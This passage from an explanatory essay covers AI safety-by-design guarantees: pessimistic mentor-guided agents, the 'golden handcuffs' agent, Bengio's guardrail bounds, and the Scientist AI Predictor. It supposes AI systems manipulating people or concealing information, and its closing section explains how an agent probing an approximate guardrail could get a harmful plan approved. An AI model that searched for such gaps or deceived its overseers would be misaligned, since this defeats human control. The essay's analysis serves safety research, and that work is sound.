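where β is the degree of pessimism, w is the prior probability of the true model, and c is the prior probability of the "no reward after the event" model divided by w. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.01, a 95% pessimistic agent gets a bound of 50, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. To bring the bound down to 5%, the agent has to be 99.995% pessimistic. Letting the mentor act for a while at the start would help, because the evidence would raise the probability of the true model.

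The guarantee covers only what the agent does by itself, so people must trust the mentor not to cause the disaster. The guarantee also makes the agent avoid unprecedented events that people would welcome. Even so, in the long run the agent's plans earn at least as much reward as the mentor's, and it asks for help less and less often. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between a better and a worse action, and the agent learns to choose the better one more often.

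In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get a similar effect by making an agent believe it has a lot to lose. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes it could receive a very large penalty, −L. Suppose that familiar behaviour reliably earns 0.9, while a new scheme would earn 1 if it worked and −1,000 if it failed. The agent then avoids the scheme if it thinks the chance of failure is more than about 1 in 10,000. Whenever the reward it expects drops below a set level, a safe mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's average shortfall against its best mentor shrinks towards zero. They also prove that if an event is simple enough to describe and check, the agent's own plans won't cause it before a mentor has.

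### The theory that nobody included

Bengio and colleagues' bound and Cohen and Hutter's both assume that the true theory is among the hypotheses the system considers. If that theory has a prior probability of zero, neither a smaller α nor a more pessimistic agent can restore the guarantee. This is the same completeness uncertainty the engineer faced in listing the ways a rod can fail, but the list must now cover theories about the whole world.

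Suppose a guardrail of this kind had checked the design of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge using only theories about static loads. Some would have assumed weaker steel and others stronger wind, but none would have included flutter. Even using the most alarming plausible theory, the guardrail would have approved the bridge in a wind of 42 miles per hour.

In principle, Cohen and Hutter's agent can consider every model that a computer could simulate, at least approximately, so it is hard to think of a world that the list omits. But nobody can carry out the calculation for so many models. The more models there are, the less prior probability the true one is likely to have, so the agent must also be more pessimistic. Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing from the list and the data are independent samples, belief will settle on the theories that come closest to predicting the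 data. Those theories may predict ordinary days very well and still be wrong about rare disasters.

A catch-all hypothesis that "something unforeseen will go wrong" doesn't solve the problem. If it applies equally to every action, a cautious guardrail must either reject every action or ignore the hypothesis. Cohen and Hutter's agent can treat actions differently because its alarming models concern events that have never happened. This works as long as precedent is a good guide to what is safe.

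### Training a system to predict honestly

Bengio and others have since proposed Scientist AI, a design whose central part, the Predictor, forecasts what will happen instead of acting to bring anything about. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes a software update and the Predictor estimates the update's likely consequences. Training does not reward the Predictor for changing the world, which is meant to remove any incentive to manipulate people or conceal information.

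The training data also separate what people said from what is true. If a company says its product is safe, the data show that the company said so, and the Predictor has to infer from all the evidence whether the product is safe. This is meant to keep the Predictor from imitating the biases and aims of the people whose writing it learns from.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a formal argument that a Predictor trained to approximate Bayesian probabilities is unlikely to be dangerous. The Predictor could let serious harm through only by underestimating harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper argues that such patterns are rare among the networks training might start from, and that training does not directly reward them. Under these assumptions, it proves that training has only a small chance of producing a Predictor that lets through more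 than a specified amount of harm.

The argument depends heavily on how rare the coordinated errors are. If 20 separate underestimates were necessary, and each happened independently half the time, all 20 would happen about one time in a million. If one mistaken belief could cause them all, they would be as likely as that belief. The argument also resembles the disputed counting arguments about harmful goals, although here the count is meant to be reassuring. Like those arguments, it needs evidence about what training favours.

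The proof covers dangers that arise within the Predictor. It doesn't prevent someone from making the Predictor part of an agent that acts on its forecasts.

### Why the guarantees do not transfer

These guarantees hold only for systems built to the scheme in question, not for neural networks trained by other means. A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as its source does, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning can turn a one-in-a-million action into the usual one if that action earns high scores. Behaving cautiously in tests does not make a network a pessimistic agent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) observes that most attempts at safety by design either avoid neural networks or depart significantly from the standard way of training leading models.

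A guardrail is a partial exception. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* notes that a Scientist AI could in principle check the actions of any agent, however its developers had trained it. The agent's goals could then remain unknown, but the guardrail would have to meet the conditions of its theorem and check every dangerous action. An approximate guardrail would be weakest against an agent looking for its mistakes. If it wrongly approved one harmful plan in 10,000, and the agent could try 10,000 such plans with independent chances of approval, at least one would get through about 63% of the time.
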